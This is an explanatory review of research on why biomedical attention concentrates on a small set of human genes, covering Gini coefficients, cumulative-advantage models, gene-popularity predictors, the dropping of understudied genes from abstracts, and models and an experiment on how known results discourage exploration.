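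A short formula converts one kind of coefficient into the other. If G is the coefficient among topics with at least one paper, and f is the share of all topics that have one, then the coefficient for the complete list is

G(all) = 1 − f × (1 − G)

The formula works because 1 − G is the ratio of two averages. The first is the average of the smaller paper count when two topics are drawn at random, and the second is the average count per topic. Adding empty topics multiplies the first by f² and the second by f, so it multiplies 1 − G by f. In the earlier example, five topics had a coefficient of 0.50. Adding five topics with no papers makes f equal to 0.5, so the coefficient rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

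The same formula gives the earlier estimate, a fall from about 0.65 to 0.56 across all human genes. The simulations only weakly support the rich-get-richer explanation, because a rule based on initial shares can never give a first annotation to a gene that started with none.

### Why studies disagree about the trend

Later investigators found inequality rising, falling or staying the same, depending on what they counted.

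| Study | What it counted | Genes or proteins included | Period | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Annotations | Those with at least one | 2001 to 2017 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| The same, with missing genes added | Annotations | All 20,698 | 2001 to 2017 | About 0.65 to 0.56 |
| *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* | Information about molecular function | Those with experimental annotations | 2013 to 2022 | About 0.6, with no clear fall |
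| The same | Information about molecular function | Those annotated by 2013 | 2013 to 2022 | 0.59 to 0.51 |
| The same | All papers to date | A larger set, including many without annotations | 2013 to 2022 | 0.87 to 0.85 |
| Struck and colleagues | Papers published in each period | All 20,422 | Before 2005, and since | 0.65 to 0.73 |

The two annotation studies conflict less than they seem to. Both cover 2013 to 2017, and in those years Haynes and colleagues' coefficient for experimental annotations also fluctuated around 0.5. Most of the increase they reported happened before 2013.

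The choice of proteins explains another difference. Knowledge of molecular function became more evenly spread among the 7,831 proteins that had experimental annotations by 2013, but not among all annotated proteins. This is because many of the proteins added each year had a single annotation, "protein binding", which means only that the protein attaches to some other protein. By 2022, 36% of all annotated proteins had no other annotation of their molecular function.

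To allow for such entries, *A longitudinal analysis* weighted each annotation by how surprising it was. If a term has probability p among proteins that already have the broader terms above it, it adds log₂(1 ÷ p) bits of information. "Protein binding" is so common that it adds only 0.15 bits. Huntingtin, the protein behind Huntington's disease, had 1,052 annotations of its molecular function, but about 900 of them came from large experiments and together added 5 bits. For molecular function, the Gini coefficient was about 0.4 when each distinct term counted once and about 0.6 when terms were weighted by information. This difference is almost as large as the whole increase from 2001 to 2017.

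Proteins with more papers in 2013 tended to gain more papers by 2022, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but proteins that started with more recorded knowledge tended to gain less of it. The correlation between starting knowledge and the gain was −0.24 for molecular function and −0.41 for the biological processes a protein takes part in. Some of this contrast comes from the database, which has no suitable terms for some discoveries about well-known proteins and adds experimental findings with a median delay of four years. Papers can also mention a protein without studying it, as with insulin and albumin, which appear in huge numbers of clinical reports because doctors measure them.

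A correlation of 0.94 does not imply growing inequality. If every protein's paper count doubled, the most-studied proteins would gain the most papers, but the Gini coefficient would stay the same. Here the average number of papers per protein rose 1.9-fold and the median 2.5-fold, so the counts for proteins in the middle grew slightly faster, in proportion, than the counts for those at the top.

In contrast, Struck, Mannakee and Gutenkunst (2018), in *The impact of genome-wide association studies on biomedical research publications*, found a clear increase. They used database curators' links between papers and genes to compare papers published before 2005 with those published since. The figures of 0.87 and 0.85 include every paper to date, so they change slowly when researchers change what they study.

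The comparison between human and yeast genes depends heavily on the counting method. Struck and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.43 for the genes of baker's yeast, and argued that the human figure of 0.73 is therefore not inevitable. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*, searched about 100,000 texts for the names of 6,691 yeast genes. They found that 235 genes accounted for about 45% of the literature and 640 had no paper. Their figures imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.78, higher than the human one.

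Tantoso and colleagues divided each paper among its genes according to how often it mentioned them. Their unit, the full publication equivalent, equals one paper entirely about one gene. *Darkness in the Human Gene and Protein Function Space* (2018) applied the same unit to human genes and found that fewer than 5,000 had at least 100 equivalents. Struck and colleagues appear to have counted each paper in full for every gene it covered. That method favors obscure genes in yeast, because researchers often test nearly all yeast genes at once. The difference in counting probably explains most of the gap between 0.43 and 0.78.

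The yeast literature also shows how easily a fall in newly mentioned genes can be misread. The number of yeast genes mentioned for the first time fell from about 300 a year in the late 1990s to about 30 a year recently. Tantoso and colleagues describe this as a collapse in discovery that began around 1996, when the full genome was published. But some decline was unavoidable, because only 640 genes remain unmentioned and at the old rate they would run out in little more than two years. Genes that have been mentioned but hardly studied provide better evidence. The annual number of yeast genes reaching five full publication equivalents has fallen since 2013, although about 3,800 are still below that level. *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli* reports a similar fall for little-studied bacterial genes after about 2010, when many were still left to study, while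 growth in the literature on better-known genes accelerated.

### What chance and cumulative advantage would produce

A Gini coefficient of zero is an unrealistic standard because chance alone makes counts uneven. A null model is a calculation of what the data would look like if a particular explanation, such as bias, played no part. The simplest one assigns every paper to a random gene, with equal odds for each. If the average gene has m papers and m is not too small, the expected coefficient is roughly

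G = 1 ÷ √(πm)

| Average papers per topic | Gini coefficient from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 27 | 0.11 |

The first row uses an exact calculation because the approximation is poor for small numbers. Struck and colleagues had 553,184 papers, or about 27 per gene, so chance of this kind would produce a coefficient of about 0.11 over the whole period and can't explain values of 0.65 or 0.73. But in a field with 200 papers on 200 topics, a coefficient of 0.52 would not be evidence of favoritism.

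Random assignment is too simple a model for science, because researchers build on earlier work. Physics Today's *Citation statistics from 110 years of Physical Review* explains that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the term "cumulative advantage" for the tendency of well-cited papers to keep being cited at a higher rate. The same can happen to topics. Suppose two equally important genes have one paper each, and each new paper picks a gene with a probability equal to its current share of the literature. After many papers, the first gene's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. So there is a 20% chance that one of the two genes ends up with more than 90% of the papers purely through early luck.

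If thousands of equally important genes start with one paper each and follow this rule, the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.50. None of that inequality is justified, yet it arises without anyone being prejudiced against a gene. The coefficient would be higher if some genes were discovered earlier than others.

Struck and colleagues used a more realistic version, which Thomas Pfeiffer and Robert Hoffmann published in 2007. It predicts the number of papers a gene will receive next year:

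ΔP = (k₁A + k₂P + k₃) ÷ (1 + (A ÷ S)^α)

P is the number of papers the gene already has, and A is the average for all genes. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the rate of growth, while S and α slow it down as the literature expands. Struck and colleagues fitted the model to genes that genome-wide studies had never linked to a disease. With their fitted values, when the average gene has 10 papers, the model predicts about 18 more papers the next year for a gene with 100. For a gene with none, it predicts 0.18, or about one paper every six years.

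They then looked for "hot" genes, which received far more papers in a year than the model predicted. This method can detect a change in attention, but not a long-standing bias. The model bases its prediction on each gene's past papers, so a gene that researchers have overstudied for decades will look normal.

Mihai, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Gene Popularity*, tried to estimate how much cumulative advantage contributes to a gene's popularity. They predicted each gene's number of papers from the time since its first paper and from biological features such as its activity in cells and its links to disease. Time was the strongest single predictor, and they attributed about 25% of papers to cumulative advantage. That estimate assumes that the age of a gene's literature reflects only cumulative advantage, but scientists may have discovered some genes early because those genes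 have large effects on health, in which case part of the 25% reflects importance.

### Why a heavy tail does not identify its cause

The number of papers per gene has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few genes have far more papers than average. Researchers often describe this with a power law, in which the number of genes with k papers is proportional to 1 ÷ k^α. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, found that a power law with an α of 2.53 was a plausible fit for genes with more than about 200 papers. Under that fit, genes with 1,000 papers are about six times as common as genes with 2,000.

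This pattern doesn't prove cumulative advantage, because other processes can also produce power laws. Reed and Hughes, in *Power-law distributions from exponential processes*, showed that a power law can appear when things grow exponentially and are observed after random lengths of time. The literature on every gene could therefore grow at the same underlying rate, and the distribution of papers across genes could still have a heavy tail because some genes were discovered earlier. It's also possible that a few genes matter far more than the rest, in which case a heavy tail would be appropriate.

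Even the shape of the distribution is hard to establish. Mihai and colleagues found that papers per gene roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. When they looked only at papers about one type of cell, such as T cells, the counts came close to a power law. A random sample of the same number of papers from the whole literature gave a similar result, so the change in shape came from the smaller sample and isn't evidence that cumulative advantage works within specialties. *Rah Power Laws*, a blog post, quotes a *Science* article in which Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter write that the "overwhelming majority" of the reported power laws that had been checked failed statistical tests.

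The pattern still has some uses. *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* counted the organisms in 4,615 papers. Mice and fruit flies accounted for two fifths of the papers, but popularity declined smoothly across all 287 genera, with no obvious gap between "model organisms" and the rest. This is evidence against model organisms being a separate class, although it does not explain why mice are at the top.

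Blumenthal and colleagues found that biased attention can also distort the data that investigators might use to estimate importance. Biologists often assume that a protein with many interaction partners plays a central role in the cell. To find these partners, they use a chosen protein as bait and record what attaches to it. The tests produce false positives, so proteins that are tested more often acquire more false partners. Blumenthal and colleagues simulated 16,777 proteins with no real interactions, using a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700 and the actual number of times researchers had used each protein as bait. The number of partners per protein still followed a power law, and some proteins appeared highly connected. An investigator who used the number of known partners to estimate importance could therefore conclude that popular proteins deserve their popularity, when some of their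 apparent importance comes from being tested more often.

### Comparing popularity with biological evidence

Haynes and colleagues looked for a standard that depends less on past attention. They combined gene activity data from 619 studies of 104 conditions, covering more than 41,000 patients, and ranked genes by the strength of the evidence that their activity changed in each condition. They then compared these rankings with the number of papers linking each gene to the condition. The rank correlation was effectively zero (−0.003), and it was also close to zero (0.017) when they used evidence from genome-wide association studies. The number of papers correlated only weakly (0.11) with a gene's existing annotations, which leaves nearly all the variation unexplained.

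Only 19.5% of the published links between genes and conditions appeared in the gene activity data, but a gene can matter to a disease without its activity changing. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may study genes such as *BRCA1* in breast cancer for other reasons. The correlations also cover only pairs with at least ten papers. Leaving out the less-studied pairs can weaken a correlation, and it means the calculation does not directly cover genes that researchers have ignored. As evidence of missed opportunities, the team points to its own work on *PTK7*, a little-understood gene that its data linked to lung cancer. A drug aimed at the gene's protein shrank tumors in preclinical tests and went on to an early human trial. This is encouraging, but one success does not show how often research on obscure genes is worthwhile.

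Struck and colleagues tested whether new evidence attracts research. They took 2,442 genes that genome-wide studies had newly linked to a disease and matched each to an unlinked gene with a similar publication history. The linked genes received about three extra papers on average over three years. Attention therefore responded to evidence, but the effect shrank over time. Genes with stronger statistical evidence or larger estimated effects did not receive significantly more papers after adjustment for other factors. Some of the links may be wrong, because Struck and colleagues assigned each genetic variant to the nearest gene, which is not always the one it affects.

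Popular genes also seem to differ biologically from unpopular ones. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample of less-studied ones. The popular genes were typically about four times as active across the body's tissues. Their proteins had also changed less since humans and macaques diverged, which suggests that most changes to them are harmful. If so, popular genes may be more important on average, and some of the concentration on them may be justified.

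But the same features could make genes easier to study. An active gene is easier to detect, and a gene that has changed little is more likely to have a close counterpart in mice. Eswaran and colleagues also limited their random sample of less-studied genes to those with at least ten papers each, so the comparison leaves out the most neglected genes.

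## Finding out why and where neglected genes are dropped, 2018 to 2024

A concentration study can show that a few genes dominate the literature, but not why. Two later studies by researchers at Northwestern University looked for an explanation. One tested how well a gene's physical and biological properties predict the number of papers about it. The other followed genes from experiments to published abstracts to find the stage at which neglected genes are dropped.

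### Predicting how much attention a gene gets

If scientists chose genes for their medical importance, properties with little connection to medicine should predict attention poorly. Stoeger and colleagues collected 430 features of each gene. Some, such as the electric charge of the gene's protein, could be calculated by computer from the gene's sequence. Others, such as how active the gene is in the liver, came from experiments that measured nearly every gene at once.

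Stoeger and colleagues used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They trained the model on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data, then used it to predict the number of papers on each gene in the other 10%. They repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real counts, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in the genes' ranks.

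Fifteen of the features provided most of the predictive power, and a model with only those 15 reached 0.61. They describe how active a gene is in various tissues, how abundant its protein is in a common laboratory cell line, how long the gene is, the protein's charge and tendency to repel water, whether the protein carries a signal that directs it to a particular compartment of the cell, and how badly mutations in the gene affect people or cells. Biologists had already suspected that all of these affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. Stoeger and colleagues concluded that today's research mostly follows what was easy to study in the 1980s and 1990s.

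The dates of first papers support this. Genes first reported on by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Adding the year of a gene's first paper raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.75, and adding the number of papers on its counterparts in other species raised it to 0.87. Although 0.87 is impressive for a prediction, it is weak evidence of why some genes get more attention, because the prediction is itself based on attention. A gene that matters greatly in both mice and humans would attract papers on both.

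Four of the 15 features are also relevant to medicine. They measure how well people or cells tolerate damage to the gene, and Stoeger and colleagues used a similar measure as a sign of importance. If few people carry a disabled copy of a gene, losing it is probably harmful. Part of the model's success could therefore come from scientists choosing important genes. A model without those four features would help to show how much.

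### Attention, funding and signs of importance

Stoeger and colleagues tested importance directly by checking which genes were highly sensitive to disabling mutations and which had been linked to a trait by genome-wide association studies. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show these signs of importance, but they received 13 times as much attention.

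This is good evidence that attention and importance are related, but weaker evidence that attention is out of proportion to importance, because errors in a marker of importance make the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose that 39% of the most-studied genes and 3% of the least-studied ones are important, a 13-fold difference. If the marker flags all of them but also wrongly flags 8% of the unimportant genes, it will flag about 44% of the first group and 11% of the second, which looks like a fourfold difference. Stoeger and colleagues found the biggest difference for genes that several independent studies had linked to the same trait, as expected if a more accurate marker shows more of the true difference.

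They ran a similar test on NIH funding between 1985 and 2015. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted each gene's funding. The last column gives the squared correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ranks that each model accounts for.

| Information in the model | Rank correlation with funding | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gene characteristics and the dates of first reports on related genes in other species | 0.70 | 49% |
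| The same, plus 3,176 features describing known links to diseases | 0.73 | 53% |
| Links to diseases alone | 0.43 | 18% |

Knowledge of disease accounted for 18% of the variation on its own, but adding it to the other features improved the prediction by only about 4 percentage points. The remaining 14 or so points overlap with the other features, and we can't tell from the data which of the two explains them. Funders might have supported certain genes because of their links to disease, and those genes might also be active and easy to detect.

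The disease links have a flaw that works in the opposite direction. Eswaran and colleagues point out that genes studied for longer collect more entries in disease databases, even in those that experts compile by hand. Some of the 18% may therefore reflect past attention instead of medical need.

The funding figures also depend on the paper counts. Stoeger and colleagues divided each grant equally among the papers it supported, and then among the genes in those papers, so a gene with more papers will usually show more funding. The correlation of 0.95 between papers and funding is partly a result of this method.

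### Whether the easy genes were a sensible choice

If the 15 features measure how easy a gene is to study, the model alone can't separate attention bias from a sensible preference for easier topics. Eswaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17,353 genes. A gene's average activity across tissues predicted its number of papers better than either its evolutionary age or how much its activity varied between tissues. They also found that the least-studied genes tend to have evolved more recently, so mice and flies may have no equivalents of them.

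Stoeger and colleagues reply mainly that the obstacles have weakened. They found that, of the 27% of genes without a full publication, 83% had information on possible experiments in existing databases, and 25% had at least three different types of data. Scientists could therefore start work on most neglected genes, though this work might cost more or be less productive than work on familiar ones.

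One gene, *C1orf106*, shows how long the delay can be. According to The New York Times (2018), scientists found the gene in 2002 and learned in 2011 that some variants of it raise the risk of inflammatory bowel disease, but a team showed only in 2018 that mice without the protein develop leaky guts. Stoeger and colleagues note that the gene had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, one form of the disease. Genes that are undetectable in most adult tissues usually have a small literature, but scientists have studied one such gene, *TERT*, heavily because its absence keeps cells from multiplying too much.

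Career pressures also favor familiar genes. Junior researchers who worked on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to later lead a laboratory. LabOnline's *Biomedical research — why are potentially important genes ignored?* reports that Stoeger, as a PhD student with a limited budget, used past research patterns to pick genes that would allow quick follow-up experiments and appeal to many readers. NIH grants for exploratory work did not offset these pressures, even though they do not require preliminary data. They reproduced the usual pattern, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the papers.

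### Following genes from experiment to abstract

A gene can drop out of research at several stages. Experiments might rarely detect it, the scientists who detect it might choose not to pursue it, or later scientists might ignore the result. Each stage needs a different remedy, such as better experiments for the first and different reporting for the second.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, compared the stages in four kinds of experiment that cover most or all of the genome. Association studies look for genetic variants linked to a trait. Protein-binding experiments identify the proteins that attach to a chosen "bait" protein. Expression studies compare the activity of genes between groups of samples, and CRISPR screens disable genes one at a time to see what changes. For each experiment, the team took the "hits", the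 genes with a significant result, from a public database. They then checked which hits appeared in the title or abstract of the study, and which appeared in those of later papers that cited it.

| Kind of experiment | Studies | Different genes among the hits | Hits named by the studies | Hits named by later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |
| Protein binding | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
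| Expression | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| CRISPR screen | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |

The percentages are small mostly because abstracts have little space. The 148 expression studies named 161 different genes, about one per study, and no abstract could list thousands of hits. The choice of genes is stronger evidence of bias. If scientists had picked hits at random, the named genes would have been about as well studied as the rest. The 18,295 expression hits had received about as much attention as protein-coding genes in general, but the 161 named genes were much better studied. In the four kinds of experiment, the named genes came disproportionately from the most-studied fifth of the genome.

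Later papers did little to correct this. Those that cited the expression studies named 692 of the hits, including some the original abstracts had not mentioned. But these genes were about as well studied as the original 161. Across the four kinds of experiment, later papers either repeated the original preference for well-studied genes or slightly reduced it. Richardson and colleagues concluded that scientists abandon obscure genes between finishing the experiment and reporting the results.

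That conclusion fits association studies less well. Their typical hit was already better studied than 75% of genes, and the typical named hit was better studied than 85%, so much of the skew was present before anyone wrote an abstract. Some of that skew may come from how Richardson and colleagues chose their sample. They included only studies that named at least one hit, and named genes made up 40% of all hits in association studies, which pulls the typical hit toward popular genes.

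The preference for popular genes remained when the team changed the threshold for a significant result, and when they used only one randomly chosen gene from each abstract. They also measured popularity using only papers from before 2003, because the experiment that named a gene might itself have made the gene popular. The pattern held for every kind of experiment except CRISPR screens, of which there were only 15.

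A mention in a title or abstract is still an imperfect sign of interest. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that scientists may name a familiar gene only to show that their experiment gives credible results. Richardson and colleagues accepted this limitation but defended using abstracts, partly because many full texts are behind paywalls and partly because readers see the abstract most often. The abstract of their own preprint had about ten times as many online readers as the full text. But a scientist might discuss an obscure gene at length in the paper, or start a new project on it, without mentioning it in the abstract. Richardson and colleagues also could not tell at what point between experiment and article a gene dropped out, so they could not distinguish teams that tried to study a gene and failed from teams that never tried.

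### How much a hit says about importance

For expression studies, it is hard to defend the tracing method's assumption that a hit is a sign that a gene deserves more study. The 18,295 hits include about nine tenths of all protein-coding genes, so being on the list hardly distinguishes one gene from another. *FitSNPs* found the same in an earlier collection of 476 expression datasets, where 99% of the genes with known disease variants changed significantly in at least one comparison, but so did 86% of the other genes.

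Some genes also change their activity in many unrelated conditions. *Differential and spatial expression meta-analysis of genes identified in genome-wide association studies* examined its 12 leading genes for depression and found that the activity of nine often changes in other diseases too. A hit in such a gene may reflect a general response to illness. A scientist choosing between two equally strong hits may therefore reasonably prefer the gene with a known role in the disease, because earlier evidence makes the result more believable. Richardson and colleagues' check with different thresholds reduces the concern about chance findings but doesn't exclude hits that reflect a general response.

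Association studies favor long genes. Lopes, Altab and colleagues (2021), in *Gene Size Matters*, found that longer genes contain more variants, so a study has more places where it might find a link. *GWAS and drug targets* reports that the genes in association studies averaged about 110,000 DNA letters, compared with about 60,000 for drug targets. Lopes and colleagues also found that more papers are published on genes with longer transcripts (the RNA copies that cells make of genes). Length can therefore raise both a gene's popularity and its apparent importance, which would make the focus on popular genes look more justified than it is.

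A better genetic test would not necessarily solve the problem. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compared association studies with burden tests, which combine the rare disabling variants within each gene. Across 209 traits, only 26% of the genes that burden tests found were in the regions that association studies ranked highest. For example, *NPR2* ranked second for height in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd in the association study.

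Neither method ranks genes by how strongly they affect a trait. Spence and colleagues showed that burden tests favor genes that affect one trait and little else, because natural selection keeps disabling variants rare in genes that affect many traits. Burden tests also favor long genes, which have more places where a disabling mutation can occur. The ranking from association studies depends partly on how common each variant is, which varies by chance. Both rankings are therefore imperfect standards for judging which genes scientists study, so a weak match between papers and either ranking does not prove that scientists chose badly.

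Like earlier work, *Human genetic evidence is associated with drug approval across therapeutic areas* (2026) found that drugs with genetic support were more likely to be approved. But it could not rule out that developers pursue targets more persistently when they know of such support.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers observe the same choices in a new disease. Stoeger and Amaral (2020), in *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, examined 10,395 COVID-19 papers that mentioned at least one human gene. Four kinds of genome-wide experiment had already suggested genes that might affect infection, known as hits. Depending on the kind of experiment, 29% to 44% of the hits had appeared in the COVID-19 literature, compared with 19% of all human genes. Scientists were therefore responding to the evidence, but how much attention they gave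 each gene had little to do with that evidence. The first 100 genes to appear in the literature were 29% more likely to be hits than the other genes in it, but papers mentioned them about 31 times as often.

But the four experiments rarely identified the same genes. Only 48 genes were hits in two of them, and none in three, so it is unclear how many of the ignored genes matter. The study also covered less than a year, during an emergency in which researchers had good reason to start with genes for which they already had drugs and antibodies.

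Few of the most important genes are also completely neglected. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, found that 86% of human genes had appeared in at least one title or abstract by 2018. Among the genes most sensitive to disabling mutations, only 2.2% had never appeared. This measure is less demanding than the one behind the 27% figure, because one mention is enough. Even after Stoeger and Amaral adjusted for several signs of importance, newly named genes received less than their share of papers.

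### Why scientists name familiar genes

Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones, although scientists might avoid obscure genes because they expect fewer citations. Richardson and colleagues found this by taking papers that named a single gene and comparing the number of earlier papers on the gene with the citations the new paper received. Mixing different diseases did not explain the pattern. Among 602 disease categories, 29 had a significant relationship between popularity and citations, and in 27 of those, papers on less popular genes received more citations.

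A scientist who switched to an obscure gene wouldn't necessarily gain citations. A reviewer pointed out that popular genes may attract many weak papers, which lowers their typical citation count. Richardson and colleagues found some support for this, since papers on the most popular genes were slightly more likely to be among the least cited. Papers on obscure genes may also have to be better to get published. For association and expression studies, a gene's popularity had no significant relationship with citations, so the scientists in the main analysis had few citations to gain or lose by choosing an obscure gene. But the lower chance of leading a laboratory suggests that studying obscure genes can still hurt a career.

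The team next tested 45 other explanations from earlier research. Of these, 33 were associated with whether scientists named a hit in at least one kind of experiment. The best yes-or-no predictor was whether a public collection had a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene, for that hit. In expression studies, hits were about four times as likely to appear in the title or abstract if a known compound affected the gene's activity. The best numerical predictor was the number of earlier papers on the gene.

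These results are consistent with a streetlight effect, but laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already work on, so a gene may have plasmids because it is popular. Many of the 33 factors also rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter.

Richardson and colleagues built the factors into a free program, Find My Understudied Genes, which lets scientists filter a list of hits by popularity and by the tools available. With an early version, they picked out *Sfpq*, a gene that nobody had studied in aging. It led them to hypothesize that long genes become less active as animals age. They confirmed this in several species, and two other groups soon published similar findings. But like *PTK7*, this is a single success, and the program's makers chose the example.

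A randomized trial could provide better evidence. Richardson and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen hits to the abstracts of some studies, even if the scientists had not studied those genes further. If the added genes then attracted more research than similar genes left out, omission from abstracts would be one cause of the neglect. If not, better reporting alone would probably achieve little, and a lack of tools or interest would be a more likely explanation.

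## Testing whether data and tools narrow a search, 2015 to 2026

Laboratories have more tools for the genes that scientists already study, but the earlier methods cannot show whether tools and data cause scientists to focus on those genes. They also do not show how much concentration would be efficient. A Gini coefficient of 0.73 for papers on human genes is too high only if a more even spread would have led to more discoveries. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with models, simulations and experiments.

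### How much concentration is efficient

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), a philosophy paper, describes a hypothetical community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If every chemist therefore chooses crystallography, the community fails whenever crystallography fails, even if building models would have worked.

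Kitcher gave each method a return function, which is the chance that it succeeds with n people working on it. In the simplest version, the chance is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. If N people are available and the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

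Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. The formula assigns about 53 chemists to crystallography and 47 to model-building, which gives the community an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses crystallography. But if there are only six chemists, all of them should use crystallography. The efficient amount of concentration therefore depends on the size of the field as well as on how promising its topics are.

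The best way to divide researchers between methods also depends on how returns grow as more people join, because some methods achieve little until enough people work on them. In Kitcher's version of this case, if a method can't reach its full potential with fewer people than the whole field has, everyone should work on the better method.

Selfish scientists may divide the work better than high-minded ones. If they all want a prize, and everyone who used the winning method has the same chance of getting it, some will move to the less crowded method. In the example, they settle at 68 on one method and 32 on the other, and the chance of success is still about 89%. This can fail if the less popular method needs many people to get started, because nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can help by moving whole teams at once.

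Nobody knows the return functions of a real field, so this theory cannot determine what the field's Gini coefficient should be. It also doesn't follow that scientists should always seek novelty. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy.

### Real choices and simulated ones

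Researchers can work around the missing return functions by simulating other ways of doing the same research. In 2015, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues did this for biomedical chemistry in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, using millions of articles published over 30 years. They represented knowledge as a network of molecules, linking any two that appeared in the same document. A paper could repeat a known link or add a new one, and a new link could join molecules that were close together in the network or far apart.

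The researchers first worked out which strategy scientists had followed. They then used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies and compared how many experiments each needed to make discoveries, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). As real fields matured, scientists concentrated more heavily on central, well-studied molecules, whereas the efficient strategies involved more risk and more distant connections over time. Staying close to known molecules works well in a new field, where many experiments succeed, but becomes wasteful once researchers have found most of the nearby links.

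Career incentives may explain why scientists do not change strategy. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), a later paper that describes these simulations, notes that conservative research suits people who need steady output, and that the more efficient strategies would have been riskier for them. UChicago Medicine reports that scientists in a companion study were six times as likely to repeat known links as to create new ones. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more.

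The simulations measure how quickly scientists uncover the network, not how useful each link is. A strategy could find many links between molecules but lead to few treatments. The network also contains only links that somebody eventually published, so it cannot show how many risky experiments would have found nothing.

*The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) simulated a search of the human protein network for drug targets, and the search selected 4,055. A simulation of current practice, which favors proteins that developers have already explored, selected 1,121. The wider search spread its effort almost evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.06. This result has a similar limit, because testing more targets is worthwhile only if enough of them lead to drugs.

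Evidence from citations also suggests that scientists search close to what they know. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists were more likely to combine facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries when the facts were originally closer together in the citation network. The paper acknowledges that scientists may have tried many of the other combinations but not published them because the results were negative.

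### How one good result can stop a search

These studies compare whole strategies, so they do not isolate the effect of data. Hoelzemann and colleagues built a model to isolate it. A group of players chooses among projects of low, medium or high value. The players know how common each value is, but not which project has which. They choose in turn, and then everyone learns the value of each chosen project. They all then choose a second time, from both the known and the unknown projects. Players who choose the same project each earn its full value.

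An example in their paper has five players and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. If the players have no other information, they each try a different project in the first turn. The chance that at least one is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second turn, everyone moves to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, so each player can expect 14.6 over the two turns.

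Now suppose the players learn at the start that one project is worth 6. A player who chooses it twice earns 12. A player who explores alone expects 3.6 on the first turn. On the second turn, that player has a 20% chance of earning 15 and otherwise takes the 6, for an expected 7.8 and a total of 11.4. Every player therefore takes the known project both times. They each earn 12 instead of an expected 14.6, and the group never finds a project worth 15.

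Revealing a worthless project does much less damage. The players explore the other four and have a 59% chance of finding one worth 15. Each expects to earn about 13.5. If the revealed project is worth 15, they all choose it and earn 30.

If the players could coordinate, the group would do better with the information than without it. If one player took the project worth 6 and the other four explored, the group could expect a total of 77, compared with 73 without the information and 60 when nobody explores. But each explorer gives up a safe 6 on the first turn, and all five players share whatever the explorers find.

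With these odds, the trap exists only if the medium project is worth between about 5.5 and 7.5. If it were worth less, each player would prefer to explore, and if it were worth more, the group would be better off with the information than without it. A field that concentrates on moderately good topics may therefore be making a mistake or a sensible choice, depending on how common and valuable the undiscovered topics are.

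*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) found in an economic model that the custom of publishing partial solutions can delay a full solution if it discourages important researchers from working on the problem.

### The laboratory experiment

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested their model in an online experiment in December 2024 with 180 participants, recruited mainly from students in Vienna. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance. Groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, these were worth 1, 6 and 11. Each participant played 20 rounds of two turns and was paid for one round chosen at random, plus other fees.

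The players started some rounds with no information, and in others they saw what one mountain contained. The table gives the results for the main version, in which any number of players could earn the full value of the same gem.

| What players saw first | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
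| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

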